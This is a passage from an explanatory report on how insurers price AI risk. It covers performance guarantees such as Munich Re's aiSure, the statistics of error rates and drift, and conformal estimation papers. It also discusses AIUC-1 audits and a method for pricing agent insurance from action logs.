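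From this material the insurer estimates a probability distribution for the measure, meaning how likely each possible error rate is. Berger said the threshold depends on this distribution. A vendor whose results vary a lot from month to month would therefore need a looser guarantee or have to pay more for a strict one.

The payout can be a fixed amount or the customer's actual loss. The German company TWAICE estimates the health of electric vehicle batteries from operating data and guarantees that its estimates will be within 2%. If an estimate is further off, the customer gets eight times what it paid. Carrier Management (2022) interprets this as eight times the price of the battery, but Bärnreuther says it is eight times the fee the customer paid TWAICE for that battery. His version is more plausible, because under the other an insurer would owe the price of eight batteries for each bad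 estimate.

Fixed payments let the insurer settle claims quickly and remove most of the uncertainty about severity, since the contract sets the payment for each error. But they may not match the customer's loss, because an error rate counts a missed $20 fraud and a missed $200,000 fraud equally. If the policy pays actual losses instead, the underwriter has to estimate how much each error will cost as well as how many there will be.

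During the policy term, the vendor logs the model's predictions and compares them with the true outcomes. Berger said the payout rises with the size of the shortfall, which leaves less to gain from exaggerating a small failure. A customer who finds an error reports it to the vendor with proof. The vendor pays the customer and claims the money from the insurer.

### What a test set can measure

Suppose a vendor's model screens hotel bookings for fraud. The vendor tests it on 3,000 past bookings that were not used to train it. The model misjudges 60 of them, an error rate of 2%. The vendor guarantees an error rate of no more than 3% over the next 100,000 bookings and pays $50 for each error beyond that. The first 3,000 errors lead to no payment, so the threshold works like a deductible.

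The test rate is only an estimate of the model's true error rate, because a different 3,000 bookings would have produced a slightly different count. The standard error measures this uncertainty:

Standard error = √(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 3,000) = 0.26 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. Here it runs from about 1.5% to 2.5%, entirely below the threshold.

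If the model's true error rate is 2%, chance alone would almost never trigger a payment. The model should make about 2,000 errors in 100,000 decisions, with a standard deviation of 44, so 3,000 errors would be more than 22 standard deviations above average. The test might have understated the true rate, but if that rate were 3%, a test of 3,000 cases would show 60 or fewer errors only about four times in 10,000. An underwriter who started with no opinion about the true rate and allowed for chance in both the test and the later decisions would calculate an expected payout of about $2.

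Now suppose there is a 5% chance that something changes and the error rate averages 4% over the policy term. The model would then make 4,000 errors, 1,000 of them above the threshold, and the insurer would owe $50,000. The expected payout is 5% of $50,000, or $2,500. If expenses and profit take 30% of the premium, as in the earlier example, the premium would be $3,571 before any risk loading.

Nearly all of that price depends on the 5% chance, which did not come from the test. If the underwriter thought the chance was 1%, the expected payout would be $500; at 10%, it would be $5,000. Testing the model on 30,000 bookings would narrow the confidence interval to about 1.8% to 2.2%, but the expected payout would still be $2,500.

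The test matters more if the guarantee is stricter. The table keeps everything else in the example the same and changes only the threshold.

| Guaranteed maximum error rate | Expected payout if nothing changes | Added by a 5% chance of a 4% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100,000 | $5,000 |
| 2% | About $5,200 | About $4,700 |
| 3% | About $2 | $2,500 |

At a threshold of zero, the insurer pays $50 for every error, so it mainly pays for mistakes it expects the model to make. The policy is then closer to a prepaid refund scheme than to insurance against unexpected losses, and the insurer can set most of the price from a good test. At a threshold of 3%, the insurer pays nothing for ordinary errors, and almost all the expected payout comes from drift, a change in the error rate caused by changes in the data or the world since the test.

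Even the $2 depends on a confidence interval that assumes errors are independent, but AI models tend to repeat a mistake until someone corrects it. If the bookings came in groups of ten that the model always got right or wrong together, 3,000 cases would contain only as much information as 300 independent ones. The interval would then run from about 0.4% to 3.6%, and the true rate could easily be above the threshold.

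A large test set can also contain few of the cases that matter. Suppose the vendor promises to catch 98% of frauds, and one booking in 1,000 is fraudulent. The test set would contain about three frauds, and a model that catches half of frauds would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three. This is less of a problem for credit card fraud because, as Bärnreuther points out, there are thousands of attempts every day.

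### Munich Re's two research papers

Counting errors requires the right answer for every test case. Munich Re's FAQ refers readers to two papers, both co-written by Munich Re researchers, on methods for estimating error rates when the right answers are not yet known. These methods still need some cases with known answers, called a calibration set.

Models that choose between categories, such as "fraud" and "not fraud", usually assign a probability to each possible answer. If these probabilities were reliable, an insurer could estimate a model's error rate from its average confidence, meaning the probability it gives to the answer it chooses. A model that is 98% confident on average should then be wrong 2% of the time. In practice, models are often overconfident. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) compares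 several ways to correct for this. One of them, histogram binning, takes calibration cases whose correct answers are known, groups them by the model's confidence, and checks how often the model was right in each group. If it was right in only 90% of the cases where its confidence was about 98%, the method uses 90% for new cases in that group.

Ghandwani and colleagues also propose a method that reverses conformal prediction. Conformal prediction starts with a target, such as 95%, and builds a set of answers that contains the right one at least that often. Their method starts with the model's answer, finds the smallest such set that includes it, and takes that set's error rate as the chance that the answer is wrong.

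To estimate the error rate, the method scores each calibration case by adding up the model's probabilities from its most likely answer down to the correct one. For a new case, the score is the probability of the model's chosen answer. The method then finds where this score would fall among the calibration scores, sorted from lowest to highest. If it falls at position 1,960 among 1,999 scores, the estimated chance of error is 1 − 1,960 ÷ 2,000, or 2%. The average of these chances over many new cases is the estimated error rate.

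The researchers tested these methods on five collections of labelled images and compared each estimate with a direct count of errors. No method was best for every model and dataset. The conformal method generally did best on the three collections with fewer categories, and histogram binning did best on the two with the most. An insurer also cares whether the estimates are too high or too low. Isotonic regression, a more flexible relative of histogram binning, was often accurate but tended to underestimate the error rate. The conformal method usually overestimated it, sometimes by a wide margin, but the researchers have not proved that it always will.

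The other paper, *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023), covers models that predict a number, such as a battery's health or a house's price. It presents a way to estimate the chance that a prediction misses by more than an agreed tolerance. The method uses conformal prediction, which puts an interval around each prediction. A wider interval contains the true value more often. The method finds the widest interval that fits within the tolerance and takes that interval's error rate as the estimate. The researchers prove that, on average, the simplest version of this estimate is no lower than the true failure rate. The proof is "distribution-free", meaning it does not assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

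When the tolerance is the same for every prediction and new cases resemble old ones, the method is almost the same as counting. The estimate is the number of calibration cases outside the tolerance divided by one more than the total number of calibration cases. With 60 misses in 3,000 cases, that is 60 ÷ 3,001, or 2.0%. The method is more useful when new cases differ from old ones.

### Changed inputs and changed relationships

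Prosiegel's slides distinguish two forms of drift. In covariate shift, the model sees a different mix of cases, but each kind of case has the same chance of each outcome as before. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, so the same facts about a case now indicate a different answer.

In the hotel example, suppose 600 of the 3,000 test bookings were last-minute and the model misjudged 36 of them, or 6%. It misjudged 24 of the other 2,400, or 1%. If last-minute bookings rise from 20% to 60% of the total, the error rate becomes 60% × 6% + 40% × 1% = 4%, even though the model is as accurate as before on each kind of booking. The insurer would then owe $50,000. An underwriter could work this out from the test data if someone had predicted the new mix of bookings.

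Now suppose last-minute bookings also stop being a sign of fraud, and the model's error rate on them doubles to 12%, which the insurer could not have estimated from the test data. The overall error rate rises to 7.6%, and the insurer owes $230,000.

Bärnreuther described a fraud model insured by Munich Re that had learned to treat short-term hotel bookings as a strong sign of fraud. When COVID lockdowns came, honest customers also began to book at short notice. The model flagged more of them and missed more fraudsters, and its developers could not retrain it fast enough. Munich Re had several small losses as a result.

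Singh and colleagues adjust for changed inputs by giving more weight to the calibration cases that most resemble the new ones. In their simulations, the weighted estimates remained conservative as the inputs shifted, while the unweighted ones underestimated the risk. But Singh and colleagues assumed they knew exactly how the inputs had changed, and that the relationship between inputs and outcomes had stayed the same. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models, weighting cases by how close their prompts are in meaning to the new ones. Its method outperformed standard conformal prediction on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in which every question has a known answer.

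These methods can help an insurer monitor a model once new cases arrive. They are less helpful for setting a premium, which the insurer must do before seeing next year's inputs. Ghandwani and colleagues state that most practical problems involve drift and that their method still needs an extension to handle it.

### Putting a price on drift

An underwriter could estimate the chance of drift from the history of similar models. Suppose Munich Re had watched 20 comparable models for a year each and one had drifted as badly as in the example. The best estimate would be 5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 25%, so the expected payout could be anywhere from about $60 to $12,400. The range is this wide because each model provides only one observation of drift a year, whereas thousands of test cases can establish its present error rate. The observations may also be misleading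 if all 20 models operated in a calm period.

With enough data, Bärnreuther said, an insurer can estimate a good price for today, and the uncertainty is in how the world will change. Munich Re limits its exposure to that uncertainty mainly through the terms of its cover. Its policies last one year, so it can reprice or withdraw cover when a model deteriorates. It also caps the total it insures on models of the same kind, because a new type of fraud could defeat many of them at once.

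Its underwriters also ask how quickly the vendor can retrain and replace a model, since this speed has a large effect on the expected payout. In the hotel example, a model whose error rate jumps to 4% for one month averages about 2.2% over the year, so the insurer pays nothing. If bookings arrive evenly, the higher rate has to last more than six months before the annual average passes 3%. An accurate vendor that is slow to respond may therefore be a worse risk than a less accurate one that notices problems early.

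The policy wording determines which kinds of drift the insurer pays for. MKIII, an American start-up, sells credit unions and community banks a model that predicts loan defaults, trained on over five million loan records according to Munich Re's *Case Study*. Lucas reports in *AI makes mistakes?* that the insurance covers "excess errors" by the model but not defaults caused by interest rates or a weak economy. But Munich Re's product page, *aiSure*, lists data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior" as covered. MKIII has several insurers, so the two accounts may describe different policies.

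The boundary would be hard to draw in either case. Borrowers who lose their jobs in a recession default more often than similar borrowers did before. That is a macroeconomic shock, but it is also concept drift, because the same application now implies a higher chance of default. If the model predicts a 2% default rate and the actual rate is 3%, the difference does not show how much of the increase the model should have predicted. The insurer and the lender would have to agree on how to separate the two causes before they could agree on a payment.

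### Decisions that suit this method

Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent events that each cost little. Its customers' models estimate the value of luxury goods, identify malicious websites and detect payment fraud. Each model makes the same kind of narrow decision many times, and in most cases someone eventually finds out whether each decision was right. That delay can be a problem for loans, because a borrower may default long after a one-year policy has ended.

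Open-ended output is harder to measure because, as Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* explains, a generative model handles many kinds of task and people may disagree about whether its output is good. Munich Re therefore ties the guarantee to a single task, restricts what users can ask, defines in advance what counts as a false or harmful answer, and tests a representative sample of questions. An insurer might be able to guarantee a chatbot that answers questions about one company's refund policy, but this approach cannot cover a general assistant that does whatever its user asks. Testing such assistants and AI agents requires other methods.

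Many generative products also depend on a foundation model that another company can update without notice. Munich Re says it may pause the cover, loosen the threshold or raise the fee if such a model gets worse. These terms protect the insurer from a risk it did not price, but the vendor could lose its cover just when its product starts to fail. The guarantee is therefore worth less than a fixed one at the same premium.

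The method also fails when the parties cannot agree on what counts as an error. Munich Re gives the example of a bank that uses AI to value property and can claim if the system makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Human valuers disagree with each other, so assessing such a claim takes expert judgement as well as a count of errors. Errors are even harder to define for copyright and discrimination. A test can measure how similar two images are, or how a model's decisions differ between groups, but a court may apply a different standard.

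Adversaries cause a different problem because they look for the cases that a model gets wrong. A malware detector's past error rate describes its performance against past malware, and attackers will change their methods once it works well. Yet Bärnreuther names IT security as the field where Munich Re has insured the most AI models. Guarantees are easy to sell there because customers want reassurance. Current error rates are easy to measure because security companies have plenty of data, but those rates may be among the least stable.

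### What the premium measures

Munich Re says that a model's quality and stability determine its premium. In an interview summarised on the company's page *Generating content with AI*, Michael von Gablenz, who now leads its AI team, describes the premium as a signal of model quality and a form of "soft regulation".

The premium is a weaker signal than that suggests, because it also depends on the error rate the vendor guarantees. Suppose one fraud model has an error rate of 1% and another has 2%, and both vendors guarantee 3%. If the underwriter estimates that each model has a 5% chance of reaching a 4% error rate, the two premiums are equal. A third model with an error rate of 10% and a guarantee of 11% could also cost the same to insure. Prosiegel describes the insured risk as errors above expectation. A low premium for such a policy therefore means that the insurer expects the vendor to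 meet its guarantee, but the guarantee may allow a high error rate.

An outsider who knew the threshold, the payment per error and the number of decisions could use the premium to infer how much drift the insurer expects, except that the premium also includes a loading. Vendors sometimes publish their thresholds, but premiums are generally private. Lucas reports only that MKIII's customers together paid "millions of dollars" for "tens of millions" of cover, so the premiums could be anywhere from about 2% to 45% of the limit.

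The insurers' own results would show whether they have estimated drift accurately. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that there is already claims experience with this kind of cover, but he gave no figures. Munich Re has written aiSure policies for eight years but publishes no separate loss figures for them, so outsiders cannot compare its expected and actual payouts.

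## Tests, audits and action logs in place of claims data

Unlike a performance guarantee, liability cover for a chatbot or an AI agent does not state in advance what the insurer will pay for each error. Most errors cost the insurer nothing because nobody notices them or nobody sues, but a few lead to claims whose size depends on who was harmed and what a court decides. Underwriters have few past claims to show how often errors lead to claims, so they propose to estimate the cost from tests of the system, audits of the company that runs it, and logs of the system's actions.

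### A formula for agents

Trout and colleagues give the calculation in outline:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity, probability and exposure together produce the expected loss, and each draws on different evidence.

To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues would start with the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI. They argue that a chatbot that reproduces a copyrighted text creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so, and that the same is true of data breaches, bad financial advice and defamation. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail, provides the upper end of the range. Testers record the worst result, such as the most sensitive data the system discloses. If sustained attempts never produce an unauthorised payment, the underwriter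 can lower the estimate of the largest losses.

How much an insurer can infer from red teaming depends on how good the testers are, because failing to make a system cause a certain harm doesn't prove that it can't. A successful attempt does prove that it can, so red teaming sets a minimum for the worst case. Insurers would prefer to know the maximum, but in practice they have to set one themselves through the policy limit.

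Insurers can estimate the probability of failure from performance evaluations, which test the system under the conditions of ordinary use and count how often it fails. Trout and colleagues compare the result to an actuarial table produced by simulation. An evaluation describes the current version of one system, whereas a table of past claims would average over many systems, some of them obsolete. This matters because two products built on the same foundation model can fail at very different rates, depending on their instructions, data sources and safeguards. Trout and colleagues recommend benchmarks, the standard test suites that developers use to compare models, for sorting applicants and spotting trends, but not for pricing a specific deployment.

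Usage records, such as the number of calls to a model or the amount of text it processes, provide a measure of exposure. Insurers usually use revenue or staff numbers, but these can be poor measures of AI use because a large company may run one internal tool that summarises documents while a small one runs many customer-service agents.

The system specification term adjusts the price for features that seem to affect risk, even if nobody can say by how much. These include whether customers use the system directly, whether it carries out actions or only recommends them, and whether a person must approve important actions. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear insurers, who have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and to cyber insurers, who give discounts of up to 25% for strong security. This term can count a safeguard's benefit twice. If the safeguard was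 on during the performance evaluation, the measured error rate already includes its benefit, so a further discount makes sense only for dangers that the evaluation missed.

The sector term raises the price where mistakes cost more. An agent in financial services can attract regulators' attention and cause market losses, while the same agent managing a shop's stock probably won't. The accumulation loading covers the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. The formula then divides by one minus the profit margin, as in an ordinary premium, but it has no separate term for expenses, so an insurer would have to add its commissions and running costs.

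Trout and colleagues call the formula schematic and do not put numbers in it. Its terms are multiplied together, so small errors compound. An underwriter who set each of the six terms 20% too high would charge about three times the right price.

### From errors to claims

Suppose a company's customer-service agent will handle one million conversations next year. A performance evaluation finds harmful errors in 0.2% of test conversations, which implies 2,000 errors in the year. The underwriter assumes that one in every 2,000 such errors leads to a claim and that a claim costs $25,000. The calculation is:

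Expected loss = 1,000,000 × 0.002 × (1 ÷ 2,000) × $25,000 = $25,000

If expenses and profit take 30% of the premium, the price before any risk loading is $35,714, or about 3.6 cents per conversation.

The company's records give the number of conversations, the test gives the error rate, and similar lawsuits give some idea of the cost of a claim. Nobody has measured what share of errors lead to claims. The formula has no separate term for this share, so its "probability" has to be the probability of a claim, while an evaluation gives only the probability of a failure. The table varies the assumed share and keeps everything else the same.

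| Harmful errors per claim | Expected claims | Expected loss | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | $250,000 | $357,143 |
| 2,000 | 1 | $25,000 | $35,714 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 | $2,500 | $3,571 |

The uncertainty in the test is small by comparison. If the evaluators checked 10,000 conversations and found 20 harmful errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 0.11% to 0.29%, and the expected loss would range from about $14,000 to $36,000. More testing would narrow both ranges but would not help the underwriter choose between the rows of the table.

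A fairly small number of claims would help much more. An insurer with 20 policies like this one should see about 20 claims in a year. If it saw exactly 20, the 95% interval for the true average would run from about 12 to 31, or one claim for every 1,300 to 3,300 errors. That ratio would change with the mix of errors, because a wrong drug dose might lead to a lawsuit but a wrong opening time almost never does. It would also change with the law. Trout and colleagues point out that a single ruling can change what courts expect of every company that uses a technology.

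Insurers can use tests to set relative prices even when the absolute level is a guess. If two retailers use agents for the same work and one agent makes half as many harmful errors in tests, its expected loss should be about half as large, whatever the true ratio of errors to losses. This assumes the agents make similar kinds of errors and have similar customers. Outsiders could use these premiums to see which agent the insurer considers safer long before the premiums become a reliable guide to how much harm either agent will do.

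### What an AIUC-1 audit provides

For many policies, testing the applicant from scratch would cost more than the premium. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely on technical standards, so that one audit produces evidence any underwriter can use. They compare four standards and frameworks, including AIUC-1, which AIUC writes and maintains. Three of the researchers work for AIUC and disclose the conflict. The table shows how each standard or framework treats hallucination.

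| Standard | Publisher | What it asks for on hallucination | Sets a pass mark for tests | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | No specific measure; companies define their own checks | No | Probably every five years |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | Recommended safeguards and measurement | No | Every few years |
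| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance | A general check for invalid output | No | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | AIUC | Specific safeguards and a passing score in outside tests | Yes | Quarterly |

AIUC-1 is potentially useful for pricing because it has a pass mark. An underwriter might learn how often a safeguard fails from a test result, but not from proof that a company has the safeguard.

The certification covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. It combines technical tests with an audit of the company's policies and procedures, which the standards body BSI offers to carry out. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists continuing requirements, including third-party tests at least every three months of how well the system avoids harmful outputs (such as high-risk advice, bias and deception) and outputs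 outside its intended scope.

An insurer can make such an audit a condition of cover or offer a discount for passing it. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, describes its insurance as "enabled through AIUC-1 certification". AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, says in Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* that insurers offer AI cover to companies that earn the certificate. He also told Fortune (2025) that systems that pass could get better terms, much as drivers pay less to insure cars with airbags and anti-lock brakes.

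If certification is only a condition of coverage, a company that barely passes may pay the same premium as one with an excellent score. A discount shows outsiders roughly how much the insurer thinks the audit is worth. In the conversation example, a 25% discount would save the company $8,929 a year, so the discount alone would not justify an audit that cost more than that.

ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if the tests were spread evenly. An agent that passed all 417 could still fail up to 0.7% of similar tests, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 0.2%, the figure in the conversation example, would take about 1,500 tests without a failure. Many of the tests are also adversarial and harder than ordinary conversations, so even an exact failure rate on them would not be the rate that customers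 experience.

A certificate can also lower an insurer's costs without making the AI system safer. Trout and colleagues explain that a lapsed certificate can give the insurer grounds to refuse a claim, as already happens in cyber insurance. Part of an audit discount may therefore reflect claims the insurer expects not to pay. A separate concern is that AIUC maintains the standard, issues the certificate and sells insurance to companies that earn it. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* points out that the standard relies on independent audits and adversarial testing, not on companies' own statements, but AIUC still decides what counts as a pass and gains from each customer who passes.

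The opinion article *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes that insurers require good AI governance before offering full cover and charge less for better governance, as they do with cybersecurity. Much of the evidence it suggests is documents, such as descriptions of procedures and incident response plans. Documents are cheaper to review than test results but easier to get wrong. Trout and colleagues warn that policyholders often answer insurers' questionnaires incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose.

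Government action may soon lead to more audit evidence. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). If insurers can see the results, these audits could help them judge the foundation models that many policyholders share. The audits would be much less useful for judging a retailer's chatbot, because its error rate also depends on what the retailer has built around the model.

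### Pricing from an agent's action log

An agent that edits files, moves money or changes a database leaves a log of its actions. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose a way to price insurance from these logs. Their insured unit is an episode, made up of one customer, one task and the logged actions the agent took to complete it. They argue that it makes little sense to price insurance on the model alone, because the same action can be harmless in a test environment and catastrophic in a bank's live system.

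Software first sorts each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. Fixed rules then rate the action on five scales:

- how hard it is to undo
- how much it affects
- how uncertain the agent's choice was
- when in the task it happened
- how clearly the log would show that the agent caused any harm

The irreversibility rating multiplies a weighted sum of the other four, so an action that changes nothing scores zero however uncertain it was. The score for the whole log is 60% of the average across all actions plus 40% of the average for the riskiest fifth. An S-shaped curve converts that score into an estimated chance of a claim. The expected loss is then:

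Expected loss = chance of a claim × attribution × (1 − customer's share) × average insured cost

Attribution is a number between zero and one that reduces the amount when the log gives weak evidence of what caused the harm. The insured cost is the part of a loss above the deductible, up to the limit. The premium adds two loadings:

Premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average of the worst 5% of losses

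Here θ is an ordinary percentage loading, and λ sets how much the insurer charges for the tail.

Xu and colleagues work through a coding agent that repairs some software and then updates a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read, test or check something. The database update carries nearly all the risk because the agent did not try it on a copy first. The method puts the chance of failure at 22.1% and the amount at stake at $29,200, which gives an expected loss of $6,453. The average of the worst 5% of losses is about $18,327. With θ at 5%, λ at 0.3 and a $50 administration charge, the premium is:

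1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

The result is sensitive to scoring details. The example counts only the riskiest action, but the stated rule is to count the riskiest fifth, which is two of the ten actions. Counting both would reduce the chance of failure to about 13% and the expected loss to about $3,800.

Few customers would pay 42% of the amount at stake to insure one database update. Having an engineer check it would be better, and costs $80 under the rules. In Xu and colleagues' method, the system compares the expected saving from a review with its cost before an irreversible action, and stops the agent if the saving is larger.

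### Simulated losses and real logs

Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 simulated episodes covering four types of customer and four kinds of task. A flat price for every episode differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 for prices that used the logs.

They then applied the method to 1,000 real logs from coding agents. Better pricing did not reduce the losses, since a premium only changes who pays for them. Stopping risky actions for review cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%, to about $3,100, and required a review in 18.8% of episodes. A panel of AI reviewers achieved about the same reduction but called for review in 51.3% of episodes. A simple rule that stopped every deletion, database change and financial action cut that average only to about $5,000 and required a review in 25.7% of episodes.

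Rules generated the losses in these experiments, and no insurer paid them. In the simulation, a program gave each episode a hidden chance of failure, then created a log from that chance plus some random noise. The correct price was the hidden chance multiplied by a fixed average cost for the type of task. The logs therefore contained most of the information needed to calculate the price, and the small pricing error mainly shows that the method can recover what the simulation put into them.

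Each price was also based on the log of the episode being priced. An insurer quoting in advance would have only earlier logs, so its errors would be larger.

Much of the improvement probably came from separating different kinds of work. In the simulation, a financial task has a 15% chance of a loss averaging $501,000, for an expected loss of about $75,000. A document task has a 7% chance of a loss averaging $4,100, for an expected loss of less than $300. Xu and colleagues find that under a flat price, document and web customers subsidise financial ones and eventually leave. An insurer could remove most of that subsidy without reading any logs, by asking applicants what their agents do.

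The coding logs recorded real actions, but rules assigned each log a customer type, an asset value and a dollar loss. The rules also included an assumption about how much of a loss a review would prevent, and the 72% reduction depends partly on it. Experts who checked 300 of the labelled logs left 295 unchanged. Xu and colleagues take this as support for the labels but not for the size of the losses, and they present their results as a comparison of pricing methods rather than as rates an insurer could charge.

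The most informative test measured how well the scores separated failed tasks from successful ones in 5,000 real logs. It used the AUC, which is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The rule-based model scored 0.637, and a neural network trained on the sequence of tools scored 0.676. Xu and colleagues still prefer the rule-based model because a customer or claims adjuster can see why it rated a log as risky.

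Both scores are low, and the log score used in the pricing formula does worse on its own, at 0.548. The S-shaped curve that converts this score into a probability keeps the logs in the same order, so the 0.637 must depend on additional information. In the simulation, the estimated and true chances of failure had a rank correlation of 0.948, where 1 would mean identical order. The large difference suggests that real logs are much less useful for predicting failure than the simulated ones. Even a perfect score would only have predicted which coding tasks failed, and most of those failures would never lead to a claim.

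Good information about each episode does not protect the insurer from rare, very large losses. With λ at 0.3, premiums covered claims and administrative costs in 23.8% of simulated periods. Raising λ to 1.0 increased this to 79.8% but drove away some customers. These figures exclude the capital and reinsurance that a real insurer would have.

### Why the method needs a narrow role

Xu and colleagues restrict their method to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed type of task and limited permissions. They support this with a theorem about how many past episodes an insurer needs before prices based on logs reliably beat a flat price. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, the number grows in proportion to:

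d ÷ Δ²

Here d is the number of features that describe a log, and Δ is how much an insurer's average squared pricing error would fall if the insurer knew the true expected cost for each kind of customer and log. The number of episodes required doubles if d doubles and quadruples if Δ halves.

A defined role limits d because it restricts the agent's tools and the number of steps it can take. With five features per action, a task of at most ten actions has up to 50 features, and one of 200 actions has up to 1,000. A general-purpose agent has no such limit. Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers can use the method for roles such as translation, compliance review and coding, but not for agents that explore freely or set their own goals.

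The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion, because it shows that a certain number of episodes is enough without showing that an insurer with fewer must fail. A good summary of a general agent's behaviour might also need few features, and Xu and colleagues accept that prediction may be possible in such cases. Their argument about the contract is stronger. Without a defined role, the customer can't tell which activities the premium covers, and an adjuster can't check why a log received its rating.

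The theorem also assumes that episodes are independent, which is false when one fault affects many customers. It further assumes that future episodes resemble past ones, and a model update breaks that assumption. Xu and colleagues deal with updates by having the insurer reassess the risk after a major upgrade.

### How tests can mislead an underwriter

A performance evaluation predicts errors in real use only if the test conversations resemble real ones. Customers may ask about subjects the testers left out or have much longer conversations than those tested, and the company may start using the agent for something new. Trout and colleagues give the example of a customer-support agent that begins to answer more questions about personal finance. This change in the questions it receives, a covariate shift, could make the agent a much worse risk.

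Someone also has to decide which test answers are harmful, and small mistakes matter when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 0.2% of conversations are harmful, but the grader, which may be another AI model, also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. The measured rate would be about 0.7%, and the expected loss in the conversation example would be about $87,000 instead of $25,000. Having people check the flagged conversations would correct this but would cost money.

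Linking premiums to test results also gives companies a reason to prepare for the test. A vendor that knows the questions can fix only the failures they reveal and leave similar ones in place, in which case its premium would fall by more than its risk.

Deliberate misuse is even harder to price because red teaming can estimate how often an attempt succeeds but not how many people will try. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, 100 attempts a year produce an average of 0.1 incidents and 100,000 attempts produce 100. People who misuse a system may also change their methods after the test, as malware authors do. Xu and colleagues would exclude harm caused by outsiders who manipulate an agent's inputs, unless the customer had followed specified controls and the contract covered the remaining risk. The premium for a policy with that exclusion is therefore a poor measure of the danger of manipulation.

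The system can change during the policy year. The evaluator METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI's time horizon on a set of largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year. This doesn't mean that errors become ten times as frequent or costly, and a company can keep using an old model. But companies tend to give more capable agents longer tasks and wider permissions. An evaluation of an agent that drafts replies would not help price the same agent once it can issue refunds.

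### Repeated tests and usage-based premiums

Trout and colleagues answer these objections by proposing continuous underwriting. They would repeat technical tests with the latest methods about every three months, and the full audit every year. Each audit could have two rounds, with time in between for the company to fix any problems found in the first. Companies that fixed them would keep their terms, and the others would face a higher premium or lose their cover at renewal. At METR's rate, the time horizon would still grow by almost 80% between quarterly tests.

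Some companies propose to retest an AI system whenever it changes. Insurance Journal's *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk* (2026) describes how the start-up Harbor lists all of a company's agents, measures the risk of each one, and measures it again when the agent's model, tools or data change. Harbor also checks the agents' decisions against the company's own rules, blocks those that break them, and insures the remaining risk. Co-founder Jesús Santos says that assessing risk at a single point in time "seems useless" at the current pace of development. Harbor has a commercial interest in that view, but its approach does address updates that a quarterly test would catch weeks late. It does not address changes outside the system, such as new customers or new forms of misuse.

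Usage-based premiums rise and fall with volume. Suppose the company in the conversation example expects one million conversations but has three million. Its expected loss rises from $25,000 to $75,000, more than a fixed premium of $35,714 would cover. At 3.6 cents per conversation, the insurer would collect about $107,000. Such jumps in use may be common. Trout and colleagues report, citing informal evidence from AIUC's partners, that AI use typically changes sharply when a company moves from a pilot to normal operation. Charging by use would also make cover cheaper for companies that use AI only occasionally.

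To count usage, insurers would need data from the policyholder, its cloud company or its foundation model provider. Trout and colleagues favour partnerships with these suppliers, which can see much more than the number of calls. A foundation model provider may know which version of the model a customer uses, whether the customer has turned off its content filter, how often the filter blocks requests, and which tools the agent uses. An insurer could then learn that a support agent had started to make payments without waiting for the next audit. But the provider has an interest in what the data shows, because a claim may depend on whether its model or the customer's software was at fault.

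A premium can also follow the risk too closely. Xu and colleagues describe a price index that rises or falls during a task as the agent acts. If an insurer raised the price every time an agent became more dangerous, the customer would pay for most of the deterioration and be insured mainly against bad luck. A price fixed for a year protects the customer against changes in the system, but the insurer then bears a risk that no test has measured. Usage-based cover with a fixed rate per conversation is a compromise in which the customer pays more as usage grows and the insurer bears any rise in the error rate until renewal.

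### Whether test scores predict claims

All of these methods work only if systems with better scores produce fewer or smaller claims. Trout and colleagues believe they do but lack the data to show it. They expect insurers to learn from the first years of frequent auditing which controls reduce losses and which evaluations best predict losses.

For now, Trout and colleagues rely on evidence from cyber insurance, where some insurers scan policyholders' systems continuously and warn them of weaknesses. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the gap between the five that paid out the smallest share of premiums in claims and the five that paid out the largest widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues attribute part of this to better selection of customers and stricter security requirements.

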